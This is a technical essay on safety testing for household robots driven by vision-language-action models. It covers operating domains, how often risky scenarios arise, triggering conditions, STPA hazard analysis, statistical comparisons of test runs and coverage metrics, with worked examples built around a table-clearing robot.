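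A list of objects can miss a hazard if it omits how the objects are connected. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has looped around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm could pull the pitcher off the table without touching it, so a collision check would not detect the danger. They suggest testing pairs of scenes that differ only in whether moving the lamp can pull the pitcher. The description therefore needs relations such as "cord passes through handle". It also needs a record of what happened before the episode began, because two scenes that look identical can call for different behaviour. For example, a folded cloth may hide wet paint from an earlier task.

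After writing down the domain, the tester can combine its conditions with the robot's behaviours: approaching the table, grasping, carrying, putting down and giving way to a person. One family of test scenarios would have the robot carry a full glass of warm tea through a 90 cm passage in dim light while a toddler walks in from behind. The pass criteria would cover spills as well as contact, and would set a lower speed limit for a full glass than for an empty one.

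### What the taxonomies of generalisation omit

Robot researchers have drawn up their own lists of conditions, mainly to find out how far a policy's skills extend beyond its training. The most detailed is STAR-Gen, from *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a base task such as "put carrot on plate" and changes one thing at a time. A change is visual if the initial images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if the robot has to move differently. Combining these categories gives 22 axes, including camera viewpoint, object shape, surface height and rephrased instructions.

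They tested three open VLAs on four base tasks and 55 variations covering 13 of the axes, with five trials per condition. The models struggled on most axes. A model that did well on one purely visual axis tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.84. For purely semantic axes the correlation was −0.07, so a model that handles rephrased instructions may still fail when the instruction refers to an object by its colour. Three models is a small sample, but the result is a reason to test several kinds of wording rather than just one.

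STAR-Gen's largest omission for safety is that none of its 22 axes covers people, pets or anything else that moves by itself. It includes hidden properties such as mass, friction and fragility, but doesn't measure what happens when the robot misjudges them. Changing "pick carrot" to "pick knife" counts as a change of noun, even though the robot would now be holding a blade. A trial that ended in a dangerous or irrecoverable state lowers the success rate no more than one that ran out of time. Testing one change at a time also misses hazards that arise only when conditions combine, such as a full cup, a wet floor and a child.

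A successor called RADAR, introduced in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026), measures how new a test is to a particular model. It uses the policy's internal representations to find the most similar training examples, and a vision-language model then judges whether the test is familiar, looks new or requires new movements. The judgement was correct in 92.5% of cases for one family of tasks and less reliable where the visual differences were subtle. RADAR could help a tester find gaps in the training data, but it compares only the starting images and instructions, so it would miss a child who enters halfway through the test. It also excludes changes that affect only the wording.

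Other recent lists also emphasise skill. *X2Real* (2026) names objects, environments, instructions, task configurations and robot bodies as the dimensions to vary. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) states that benchmarks for such policies focus on generalisation rather than repeatability, speed or safety. It also reports, from earlier benchmark studies, that policies are usually more sensitive to camera viewpoint and starting positions than to lighting and background. Safety tests therefore probably need to vary camera viewpoint and starting positions in the finest steps.

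### Instructions without a limit

A robot foundation model accepts any instruction, so someone who bought a robot to clear tables will eventually tell it to scrape the leftovers into the dog's bowl or pass the bread knife to a six-year-old. The exposure distribution therefore includes tasks that no tester has thought of. Testers can deal with this in three ways, each of which leaves a different gap.

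Restricting the robot's tasks gives the clearest safety claim. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the risk of general-purpose models is intractable to evaluate because they lack an operating domain, and that each intended use needs its own assessment. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design rather than a generic vehicle. A robot maker could offer a menu of tasks, or use a separate model to translate whatever the user says into one of a few approved instructions. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues note that testers can then give less priority to semantic variation. But the translator becomes part of the system, so testers also need to check whether it turns requests into the wrong approved task. A menu also limits only the instructions, so a robot told to "clear the table" could still encounter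 a leaking battery on it.

Grouping tasks by physical action and hazard preserves more of the robot's generality. Eight actions, such as carrying, pushing, pouring and wiping, crossed with seven hazards, such as heat, sharp edges and chemicals, give 56 groups, and most household requests would fall into at least one. *SafeStage* (2026), a safety benchmark for manipulation, supports this approach by observing that many hazards arise from task-specific physical relations rather than direct collisions. The groups must therefore also include the object's destination, since putting a metal cup in a microwave is dangerous but putting it on a shelf is not.

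A tester could generate tasks automatically to fill the groups. In *ScaleEvals*, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) use one vision-language model to look at the real scene, propose tasks and label the skills involved, and another to grade the attempts. Their ranking of five policies correlated at 0.94 with a separate manual evaluation. This supports using the method to compare skill, but the proposed tasks are not a sample of what families ask for. Grouping also assumes that the policy behaves similarly throughout a group, and the STAR-Gen results cast doubt on this when the wording changes.

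Testing whether the robot declines is the only approach that deals directly with requests outside the domain. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) includes unsafe, contradictory and ambiguous instructions, which could serve as a starting set. The tester needs to measure both how often the robot attempts something it should decline and how often it refuses something it should do, since a robot that refuses everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

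A high refusal rate may still not be enough. Suppose 1% of requests to the table-clearing robot fall outside its domain and it declines 95% of them, so that it attempts an unsuitable task in one episode out of 2,000. If one in 10,000 of those attempts injured someone, these injuries alone would reach the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per episode.

Declining a task can also be dangerous. Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes Chinese standards under which a humanoid in an unfamiliar situation must default to a safe state, such as freezing or slowly lowering its arms. Neither is safe if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil above a child. Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot which abandons a task must first secure whatever it is carrying, so a refusal test should include requests that arrive mid-task.

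For a first product, restricting the domain is probably the only approach that can support a numerical limit. Grouping can then organise the tests inside the domain, and refusal tests can check its boundary.

### Where exposure frequencies could come from

Even a good description of the domain doesn't show how often each scenario occurs. Logs from robots in use would be the best source of these frequencies, because they record how people behave around the robot. Shinde and colleagues propose labelling each segment of a driving log with the behaviour and conditions it contains, but leave this to future work. A company that runs customers' robots from the cloud could do the same if the customers agreed, but no developer seems to have published such logs for home robots.

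Training data are a poor substitute for a description of the conditions in which the robot will work. *Ego Guidance* (2026) filtered DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings, to keep only successful episodes with movement and valid labels. About 38,000 episodes, or 66%, remained. This filtering is sensible for teaching a robot, but an estimate of exposure based on the remaining episodes would omit those in which something went wrong.

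Video from head-mounted cameras is much more plentiful. According to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), the older Ego4D collection has 3,670 hours of daily life from 931 people in 74 locations. In *Ep#102*, Paxton (September 2026) discussed a newly released collection of 100,000 hours that spans cleaning, construction and shop work. But companies commission much of this kind of footage. In *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, Hadid (2026) reports on people paid to film their own chores. Someone paid to film a chore may well send the children out of the room first. *λ0* (2026), which describes a 500-hour collection, cautions that its example images are not an estimate of how often tasks occur.

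The number of hours recorded can also mislead. One hour from each of 100 families gives a better estimate of how many homes have a toddler than 100 hours from one family. The median contributor to HubEgo-100K recorded only 21 minutes, which is useful for comparing homes but unlikely to capture a rare event in any one of them.

Injury statistics can show which hazards deserve attention, such as scalds in small children, but not how often those hazards arise. Experts can estimate the frequency of anything, but not precisely. In Khlaaf's example risk table, "occasional" means a probability between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. If experts say that people occasionally reach across the table, and the robot injures one in 100,000 of those who do, the contribution to the residual risk is between 0.2 and 20 times the limit.

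### How an error in exposure changes the risk

Because the residual risk is a weighted sum, an error in one weight matters in proportion to how dangerous that kind of episode is. Suppose testers have these figures for an improved version of the table-clearing robot:

| Kind of episode | Share of episodes | Injuries per episode | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reaches across the table | 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
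| A toddler is within reach of the arm | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Everything else | 98.9% | 1 in 100 million | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total is 3 × 10⁻⁸, comfortably below the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Now suppose the share with a toddler is wrong by ΔP. Since the shares must add up to one, episodes move from "everything else", and the risk changes by

ΔR = ΔP × (f_toddler − f_else)

If toddlers are actually within reach in 1% of episodes, the total rises to 12 × 10⁻⁸, more than twice the limit. Doubling the share of episodes in which someone reaches across would instead add only 1 × 10⁻⁸, and the robot would still pass. A kind of episode that nobody listed has an assumed share of zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

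Risk also varies between homes, which the average doesn't show. In a family whose toddler is within the robot's reach during a fifth of all episodes, the risk is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per episode, or 40 times the limit. The maker could exclude homes with toddlers from the domain, but toddlers also visit homes where they don't live, such as their grandparents'.

Testers can use the same formula to work out how accurately they need to know the exposure. With the other figures unchanged, the robot meets the limit as long as toddlers are within reach in no more than about 0.3% of episodes. If testers sampled 3,000 episodes at random, each from a different home, and found toddlers within reach in three of them, they could be 95% confident that the share is below 0.26%. That study would be large but feasible, whereas demonstrating the injury rate directly would take 60 million episodes. A skilled person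 could operate the robot remotely during the study, so that families react to a real machine before anyone has to trust the policy.

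## Finding the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour

A tester who knows what happens in people's homes, and how often, still has to find out which of those conditions the robot handles badly. Under ISO 21448, a suspect feature of a scenario is only a "potential" triggering condition until someone has established that it can set off hazardous behaviour. For the table-clearing robot, the search could run like this:

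1. Name the hazardous behaviour. The robot drops a drinking vessel next to a person.
2. Name a functional insufficiency that could cause it. The policy judges from camera images whether the vessel is standing on the tray, and it misjudges some vessels.
3. List conditions that could activate the insufficiency, such as clear glass, a shiny tray or low sun.
4. Build scenarios with and without each condition, keeping everything else the same.
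5. Keep the conditions that change how often the robot drops something.

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues built the last two steps into an existing test suite for automated driving. The software adds a condition's limits on visibility or friction to the test cases and compares the results with performance in normal conditions. Testers can also use it to find the threshold at which a condition begins to affect performance. *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles* (Zhu, Philipp and Howar, 2025) used a similar method to expose weaknesses in a virtual automated driving system.

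### Deriving candidates from a control action

For the first three steps, engineers often use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson. Older methods mostly start from a component that breaks. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, so it also covers unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to an assistive robot for this reason.

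The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws the control structure, meaning who commands what and what feedback comes back. Next comes a list of unsafe control actions, and finally an explanation of how each could come about. As *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains, a control action is unsafe only in a particular context, and there are four ways for it to lead to a hazard. For the command "open the gripper", they might be:

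| Way | Context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A guest has taken hold of the glass and is pulling | The glass breaks in the guest's hand |
| Given | The glass is still above the tray | The glass falls |
| Too early or too late | The arm has already begun to withdraw | The glass tips over |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The gripper opens only halfway | The arm drags the glass off the tray |

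To explain the second row, the analyst traces the control loop. In STPA, every controller has a process model, which represents whatever it controls. If the gripper opens too high, that model was wrong. Perhaps the camera couldn't show the base of a clear glass, or a reflection in the tray looked like the base. Perhaps someone moved the tray after the camera took the image used to generate the current action chunk. Each explanation gives the tester a candidate condition.

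A VLA has no separate process model that an engineer can inspect. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues more generally that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for learned controllers. An explanation such as "the glass looked as if it had reached the tray" is therefore a guess about the network that needs testing.

### Testing one candidate

Suppose the robot drops a vessel in 2 of 100 episodes with opaque cups and in 9 of 100 with clear glasses. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of

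√(0.02 × 0.98/100 + 0.09 × 0.91/100) ≈ 0.032

The 95% interval is therefore 7 ± 6 points, or roughly 1 to 13. Clear glasses probably cause drops, but the effect could be slight or very large. The evidence is weaker than the interval implies, because the formula is only approximate for such small counts. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, gives about a 6% probability of a gap at least this large in either direction if the type of vessel made no difference. About 1,000 episodes per group would narrow the interval to ±2 points.

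Glasses may also be heavier and more slippery than cups. A third group of episodes with painted glasses would separate these explanations. In a simulator, the tester can change the transparency alone. If painted glasses fall as often as clear ones, the trigger is the grip or the weight, and collecting more images of transparent objects won't help.

A tester who checks 30 harmless conditions at the usual 5% significance level should expect one or two false alarms. Retesting each flagged condition on new episodes will remove most of them.

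Missing a real trigger is harder to avoid. Suppose a condition raises the rate of serious injury a hundredfold, from one in a million episodes to one in 10,000. A test of 100 episodes would still almost certainly produce no injuries, and the tester would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Measuring something that varies from episode to episode helps, such as the height of the glass above the tray when the gripper opens. If a condition raises the average height by two centimetres, the change may be detectable within a few dozen episodes.

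### Matched runs and combined conditions

In a simulator, a tester can run each starting arrangement twice with the same random seed, once with an opaque cup and once with a clear glass. If the robot also dropped the glass in the two arrangements where it dropped the opaque cup, seven arrangements got worse with the glass and none got better. The interval then narrows to between 2 and 12 points. This gain is modest, and when failures are rare it can disappear if the robot drops the cup and the glass in different arrangements. Matched runs are probably more useful for showing which episodes changed, because an engineer can replay those.

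Matched comparisons can reveal changes that an average hides. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compares robot policies on matched cases in which the camera view either stays the same or changes partway through the task. One policy succeeded in 72.5% of cases without the change and 72.6% with it. But 66 cases went from success to failure when the view changed, and 67 went from failure to success. Some of these reversals could be chance, since many policies sample their movements randomly. Running each unchanged case twice would show how many outcomes differ by chance.

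Some conditions are dangerous mainly in combination. Suppose testers add low sun to the experiment and count drops per 100 episodes:

| | Ordinary light | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque cups | 2 | 3 |
| Clear glasses | 9 | 25 |

If the effects added up, glasses in low sun would give 10 drops, from the original 2 plus 7 for the glass and 1 for the sun. The other 15 drops come from the interaction between glass and low sun, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 26. A tester who had tried low sun only with opaque cups would have ruled it out as a trigger.

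This kind of interaction occurs in real models. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, under six kinds of change, singly and in pairs, with 2,000 episodes for each. If one change preserves 80% of successes and another preserves 70%, the two together would preserve 56% if their effects were independent. Under paired changes, the model consistently succeeded less often than this calculation predicts.

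*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye et al., 2026) scored 12 VLAs under three selected combinations of changes. Robustness scores averaged 16.5 when the changes belonged to one category and 2.9 when they spanned three, although the combinations also differed in content. Training on the combination itself seems to work better than training on each change separately. It raised π0.5's score on new scenarios by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9.

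Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Thirty conditions form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and testing the pairs alone, at 100 episodes each, would take 43,500 episodes. STPA lets testers start with pairs that share a mechanism, such as glass and glare.

### Failing the task and causing harm

A drop in the success rate doesn't show that a condition is dangerous. The 200 episodes with cups and glasses in ordinary light might have ended like this:

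| Outcome | Opaque cups | Clear glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, nothing dropped | 93 | 66 |
| Task completed, something dropped | 1 | 4 |
| Task failed, nothing dropped | 5 | 25 |
| Task failed, something dropped | 1 | 5 |

A benchmark that counts only success would show a fall from 94% to 70%. Twenty of those 24 extra failures are harmless, such as when the robot couldn't find the glass and gave up. The benchmark would also count as successes the three extra episodes in which the robot dropped something but still cleared the table.

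Current models often complete tasks unsafely. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which adds safety checks to existing simulated benchmarks, the fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% behaved unsafely in 18–28% of episodes. In *SafeStage*, policies completed the task but broke the assigned safety requirement in 23.9% of all episodes. *RoboPRO* (2026) treats fragility and collisions as separate problems, because a policy that forces its way past a cabinet door can still get a perfect success score.

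Success and safety can also move in opposite directions. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) examines VLAs whose cameras go black or supply outdated images, and records success, contact with other objects, excessive joint motion and drops. Different camera faults produced similarly low success rates but different physical risks. Some remedies restored success in certain conditions while increasing unwanted contact in others. In *ShieldVLA* (2026), by contrast, changes to colours and lighting in one navigation benchmark slightly reduced a policy's safety violations. Testers therefore need to record both success and safety in every episode, and developers who fix one need to recheck the other.

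### What makes VLA models fail

Researchers have studied what makes VLAs fail at tasks much more thoroughly than what makes them unsafe. The findings on task failure are still a good source of candidate triggers of unsafe behaviour, as long as nobody treats them as confirmed.

The check mentioned earlier, in which moving the objects cut two models' success to zero, comes from *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers changed the objects, their positions, the instruction, the task or the surroundings, and ran 50 episodes per task. The individual failures are more informative than the scores. When the researchers told a model to pick up salad dressing but had put a can of soup in its place, the model picked up the soup. When they removed the object altogether, the arm still reached for the object's usual position and closed its gripper on nothing. Replacing the instruction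 with random letters hardly changed the arm's movement.

A home robot that reaches for the remembered position of a glass could be dangerous if a hand is there instead. Zhou and colleagues did not test this scenario, but it would be an obvious one to build.

Fei and colleagues tested ten open models under seven kinds of change, then built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. Newer models have since been tested on it. The table gives success rates in percent. The figures for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed* (2026), and those for ΔWAM, a world-action model, come from *ΔWAM* (2026).

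| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56 | 14 | 66 | 61 |
| Robot's starting pose | 32 | 6 | 61 | 96 |
| Object layout | 74 | 69 | 79 | 58 |
| Wording | 80 | 59 | 84 | 91 |
| Lighting | 89 | 85 | 95 | 87 |
| Background | 93 | 81 | 94 | 94 |

The 2026 models have improved a lot, especially on starting pose, but moving the camera still causes many failures. The rows don't measure equal amounts of change. The camera could move to twice its original distance or swing up to 75 degrees around the scene, which is unlikely if it is bolted to the robot. *RoboSeed* also cautions that the categories differ in difficulty and that its comparison does not establish causes.

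A small knock to the wrist camera is more plausible in a home. Yang and colleagues found that in most successful episodes the wrist camera was close to its normal position, while the external camera could move further. The same models succeeded in 90–100% of episodes under large changes in lighting. Wrist cameras may explain some of this tolerance. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external view, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43–67% of episodes.

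A model may also do well on reworded instructions because it ignores them. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on one group of tasks with no instruction, so rewording could hardly have affected its results there. When researchers changed the requested item from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. A household robot like this might clear the table reliably but ignore "leave the knife where it is". Testers should therefore include instructions that call for different movements in the same scene, as well as different wordings of one request.

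Newer tests show that triggers vary between models. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths to seven VLAs, with a matched normal run for each task and seed. Across 93,800 episodes, blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage on average, leaving the models with a third of their normal success rate. Irrelevant text in the instruction almost eliminated success for two models even at the mildest strength, while the other five kept 60–73% of their normal success rate. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a model whose success rate does not fall when the wording changes but is only 9.8% when the camera moves. Triggers found in one model are therefore only possible triggers for another, including a fine-tuned version of the same model.

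The timing of a change also matters. In *LIBERO-MAX*, moving the target during an episode caused the largest performance loss for 11 of 14 policies. A test set that changes only the initial scene would miss this effect, even though people at a table often move things while a robot is working.

### Worn joints and noisy cameras

A policy can choose a suitable movement that the arm then fails to carry out accurately. *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboStress, a simulated benchmark that models friction, slack in the gears, bending joints and errors in compensating for gravity. It combines them into seven scenarios, such as a heavy load, a warming motor or worn joints. Across these scenarios, π0.5's average success rate fell from 97.0% to 49.1% and π0's from 91.1% to 41.7%. With wear in every joint, π0.5's success rate was 29.5%.

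New robots can have this problem too. On two physical arms, one new and one used for a year, the mismatch between commanded and actual movement was 33% and 35% of the command on the researchers' scale. Their remedy updates the policy while the robot works, and it raised average success by more than 30 points on both arms. They state that it does not guarantee safety. The updates also mean that the policy in use is no longer exactly the one that testers examined.

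RoboStress counts task success, so it doesn't show whether a sagging arm merely misses a glass or knocks it into someone's lap. To confirm that a heavy load triggers unsafe behaviour, a tester would have to repeat the matched runs and count spills, drops and contact with people.

*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) comes closer to the ISO 21448 procedure. The study tested Alpamayo R1, a VLA for driving, on 1,996 recorded clips under eight image disturbances, making 15,968 comparisons with clean images. For each driving situation, it looked for the strongest image noise at which the average error in the predicted path stayed within 15% of its normal value. Over all clips, this tolerance was 50 on the study's noise scale. The tolerance was higher in four situations, at 70, the strongest noise tested, although the evidence for this difference was weak in two of them, junctions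 and stop signals.

The model tolerated more noise at stop signals than in lane keeping, but its failures there were more often severe. Among cases where noise changed the model's written explanation of its driving, 11.8% of those at stop signals had path changes in the two most severe groups, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. A robot might similarly tolerate a blurred image both when picking up a spoon and when handing over a knife, but failing with the knife could do much more harm.

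The 15% rule is stricter where the normal error is smaller. It allows about 20 centimetres of extra error for lane keeping, where the normal error was 1.31 metres, and about 37 centimetres at stop signals, where it was 2.47 metres. A fixed limit in metres could change the ranking. The test was also open-loop and had no collision data, so a large path error is only a rough indication of danger.

### Experts, predictions and language models

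Expert lists have the advantage of including reasons. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, applied methods from ISO 21448 to an automated car's path planner. They produced a structured list of insufficiencies and triggers and used it to improve the design. To keep the analysis manageable, they assumed that the planner receives accurate maps and a complete list of nearby objects. This assumption excludes triggers that arise in perception, so it would not work for a VLA. Experts can also list too much. Conrad and Schildbach note that an earlier STPA study of lane keeping included conditions that do not seem to meet ISO 21448's definition of a triggering condition.

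Prediction can reduce the number of robot trials. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) starts with runs in normal conditions, edits the images to show other conditions and uses anomaly detection to predict how the policy would perform. A developer could screen hundreds of tablecloths overnight without physically setting up each one. The statistical assurance covers only false alarms, so a condition that the method rates as harmless may still be dangerous. The method also relies on images, and an edited image of a glass won't show that the glass is slippery.

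A program can also search for failures directly. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) alters the shapes of objects until a policy fails at grasping, inserting a part or opening a drawer. The search still found significant failures when limited to small deformations. However, it varies only shape, and the task failures it finds are not necessarily unsafe.

Language models can propose whole scenarios. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used one language model to write obstacle layouts for a simulated robot that visits numbered tiles, and another to criticise them. If the robot did badly, the system wrote similar layouts, and otherwise it tried something new. They ran each layout 50 times and found that 512 of these layouts caused more collisions and fewer successes than 512 from each of two random generators.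 They then grouped the descriptions of the worst layouts and identified dense clusters of obstacles near the start as a trigger.

That conclusion still needs a matched test, because the language models tended to use the maximum number of obstacles and tiles. Their layouts also covered less of the space than the random ones, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using both. Some of the failures may be harmless, since Hodge and colleagues count running out of time as a safety risk. They ranked layouts by the robot's reward score. The layout with the lowest score had 89 collisions in 50 runs, while the second lowest had 144. The third lowest had only six, but it often led the robot to the wrong tile. A safety test would do better to rank layouts by the harm they could cause.

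None of these methods can show that a list of triggers is complete. Experts list only the triggers they can imagine, image editing tests only the changes someone requests, and the layouts in Hodge and colleagues' study contain only stationary obstacles, so they never include a child running past. A search that stops finding new triggers may have found them all, or only those in the kinds of scenario it can produce. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no absolute measure of coverage, and Expósito Jiménez and colleagues consider it impossible to cover real-world triggering conditions by hand.

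## Measuring how much of the scenario space the tests cover

Even without a complete list of triggers, a tester can measure coverage, which is the share of a defined space that the tests reach. A coverage figure means little without a description of that space. The same tests of the table-clearing robot might cover 90% of the objects in its operating domain, 30% of the pairs of conditions and 5% of what a camera recorded during a week of family meals.

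A coverage measure also needs a total to compare against. Drawing on earlier work on testing autonomous robots, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) argues that the measure should be a percentage and that testers should be able to reach 100% in practice. Kilometres driven don't meet this standard because driving has no upper limit, and the number of failures found doesn't because nobody knows how many exist. A count of simulated episodes, such as 100,000, has no upper limit either, so it doesn't measure coverage.

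| Measure | What the tester counts | Example for the table-clearing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Listed kinds of scenario with at least one test | A guest takes back a glass |
| Parameter ranges | Intervals of a range with at least one test | A hand 10–20 cm from the cup |
| Pairs of values | Pairs that occur together in some test | A clear glass in low sun |
| Recorded situations | Moments or people in real recordings that match a test scenario | A toddler filmed within a metre of the arm |

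The same tests can give very different coverage figures depending on how the parameter ranges are divided and counted. Suppose the hand enters 0.1–0.6 m from the cup and the arm moves at 0.1–0.5 m/s. Steps of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s give five distance intervals and four speed intervals. Five well-chosen tests can cover all nine intervals (100%) but only 5 of the 20 distance-speed combinations (25%). If the intervals are half as wide, the same tests cover 5 of 80 combinations (about 6%).

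Testing every combination of conditions is rarely possible. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (Amersbach and Winner, 2019) estimated how many scenarios would correspond to the distance an automated car would have to drive in a distance-based test. Developers could feasibly simulate only about a tenth of that number.

### Comparing scenarios with recordings

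De Gelder and colleagues tried out four measures on highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the car of interest and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in. They also attached 18 tags, such as "truck" or "decelerating". Their tag-based measure is

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

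Here N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and the sum runs over all 180 combinations of tag and category. Taking the minimum prevents thousands of ordinary scenarios from making up for a missing rare one. Coverage was 100% for n = 10 but lower for n = 100. The rarest combination, in which the car changed lanes in front of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moved to the right, occurred only 12 times.

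The other three measures compare the scenarios with everything in the recordings. About 75% of recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the remaining 25%, no vehicle matched any of the ten categories, and adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would have raised coverage to 100% without any new data. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories as broad as "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would also give 100% coverage.

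This is harder to do when the measure counts the vehicles near the car. All vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the same lane had a main role in some scenario, but coverage fell when the researchers included neighbouring lanes. The strictest of the four measures also counts how long each vehicle has such a role while it is nearby, and it is probably the most useful one for a home robot. If the only category is "adult seated at the table", every moment in an hour of video can be covered while a toddler stands beside the arm. If the toddler is there for ten minutes and a newly listed scenario includes them for two of those minutes, the toddler's coverage is 20%.

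These measures depend on correct labels, which are expensive for large collections of video. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) labels driving clips of about ten seconds using a list of 95 kinds of conflict from a study of human drivers. People label a small set, and a vision-language model fine-tuned on that set labels more. A third model, which needs less compute, then learns from those labels to work from sensor features the car already computes. Yildiz and colleagues acknowledge that this last model's accuracy depends on the labels it learns from. Even a small error rate can make a rare category appear well covered. If a model wrongly detects a toddler in 1% of clips without one, 10,000 such clips will yield about 100 false detections. Someone should therefore check the clips in rare categories by eye.

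Recordings can also lack information that matters. De Gelder and colleagues call this a problem of completeness, which they distinguish from coverage. For example, a video of a kitchen might show every kind of vessel but not which ones contain boiling water.

### What 26% coverage means

In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) ran 100 five-minute simulated drives and analysed them from the viewpoint of every vehicle. They split the results into 113,767 segments totalling 1,104 hours, each covering a junction or a stretch of road.

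They then sorted the segments with a tree of features based on the six-layer model. The type of road comes near the top, and features that depend on it come below, so a lane change is possible only on a road with several lanes. A logical formula decides whether each feature is present. For example, a segment counts as a junction if the vehicle is on a junction in at least 80% of its moments. Each permitted combination of features is one class. Besides the full tree, the researchers tried smaller ones:

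| Features in the tree | Share of classes that appeared |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, daylight and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing in various conditions | Over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The full tree has about 5,000 classes, of which roughly 1,300 appeared and 3,702 did not. The 26% is a share of classes, not of driving, and common classes contain far more driving than rare ones. In the tree for roads and road users, 15 of the 175 classes that appeared accounted for 75% of the segments. The 26% also doesn't measure how well any car drove, since the study only classified situations.

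Some of the missing classes may be impossible, because the tree gives only an upper limit on the number of classes that can occur. Others are missing because of the simulator. The three maps had only one junction with a yield sign, on a quiet side road, so a yield sign never appeared together with heavy traffic. Running the same simulation for longer would do little to fix this, but a new map could fix it quickly. Schallau and colleagues found such gaps by looking for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found only five pairs, which are much easier to review than 3,702 missing classes.

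### Testing values in pairs

Testers can also plan tests around pairs of conditions. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes, which form 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs. An image of a straight stone road in sunshine covers three pairs, and an image of a curvy tarmac road in rain covers three more, so the two images cover 6/21, or 29%. Adding an image of a curvy mud road under cloud raises coverage to 9/21, or 43%.

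For the table-clearing robot, suppose testers choose eight factors with four values each: the vessel, how full it is, the table surface, the light, the nearest person, what that person does, the number of other objects and the wording of the instruction. These give 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. But eight factors form only 28 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are only 28 × 16 = 448 pairs of values in total.

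Each scenario covers 28 of the 448 pairs. An orthogonal array, a standard statistical design, covers all 448 in 32 scenarios, with each pair appearing exactly twice. Testing every pair separately in 100 episodes would take 44,800 episodes. Running each of the 32 scenarios 50 times also gives every pair 100 episodes, but takes only 1,600 episodes in total.

Tests that cover a pair only once or twice can easily miss a failure that happens some of the time. In the earlier example, the robot dropped 25 of 100 clear glasses in low sun. If it drops them at the same rate here, running each of the 32 scenarios once gives only a 44% chance of seeing a drop with that pair. Running each scenario six times raises the chance to 97% but takes 192 episodes. Even six runs of each scenario would almost certainly miss an injury that happens once in 100,000 such episodes.

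Pairwise testing can also miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. The eight factors form 3,584 triples of values, and 32 scenarios can cover at most half of them. The set might never combine a full cup, a toddler and someone reaching across the table. This is a serious gap for VLAs because the models in *VLA-GAUGE* did much worse in the test where the changes spanned three categories. Covering every triple requires at least 64 scenarios, which is practical in simulation.

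Tests also miss some failures because of what happens during the episode. If the robot can't find the glass in dim light and gives up, it never carries the glass past the toddler, but the coverage table still counts dim light and the toddler as a tested pair. Testers should therefore count a pair only if the robot reached the relevant part of the task. The table can also miss differences in timing, because it may record a hand that arrives before the grasp and one that arrives during it as the same value.

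### Estimating what nobody has seen

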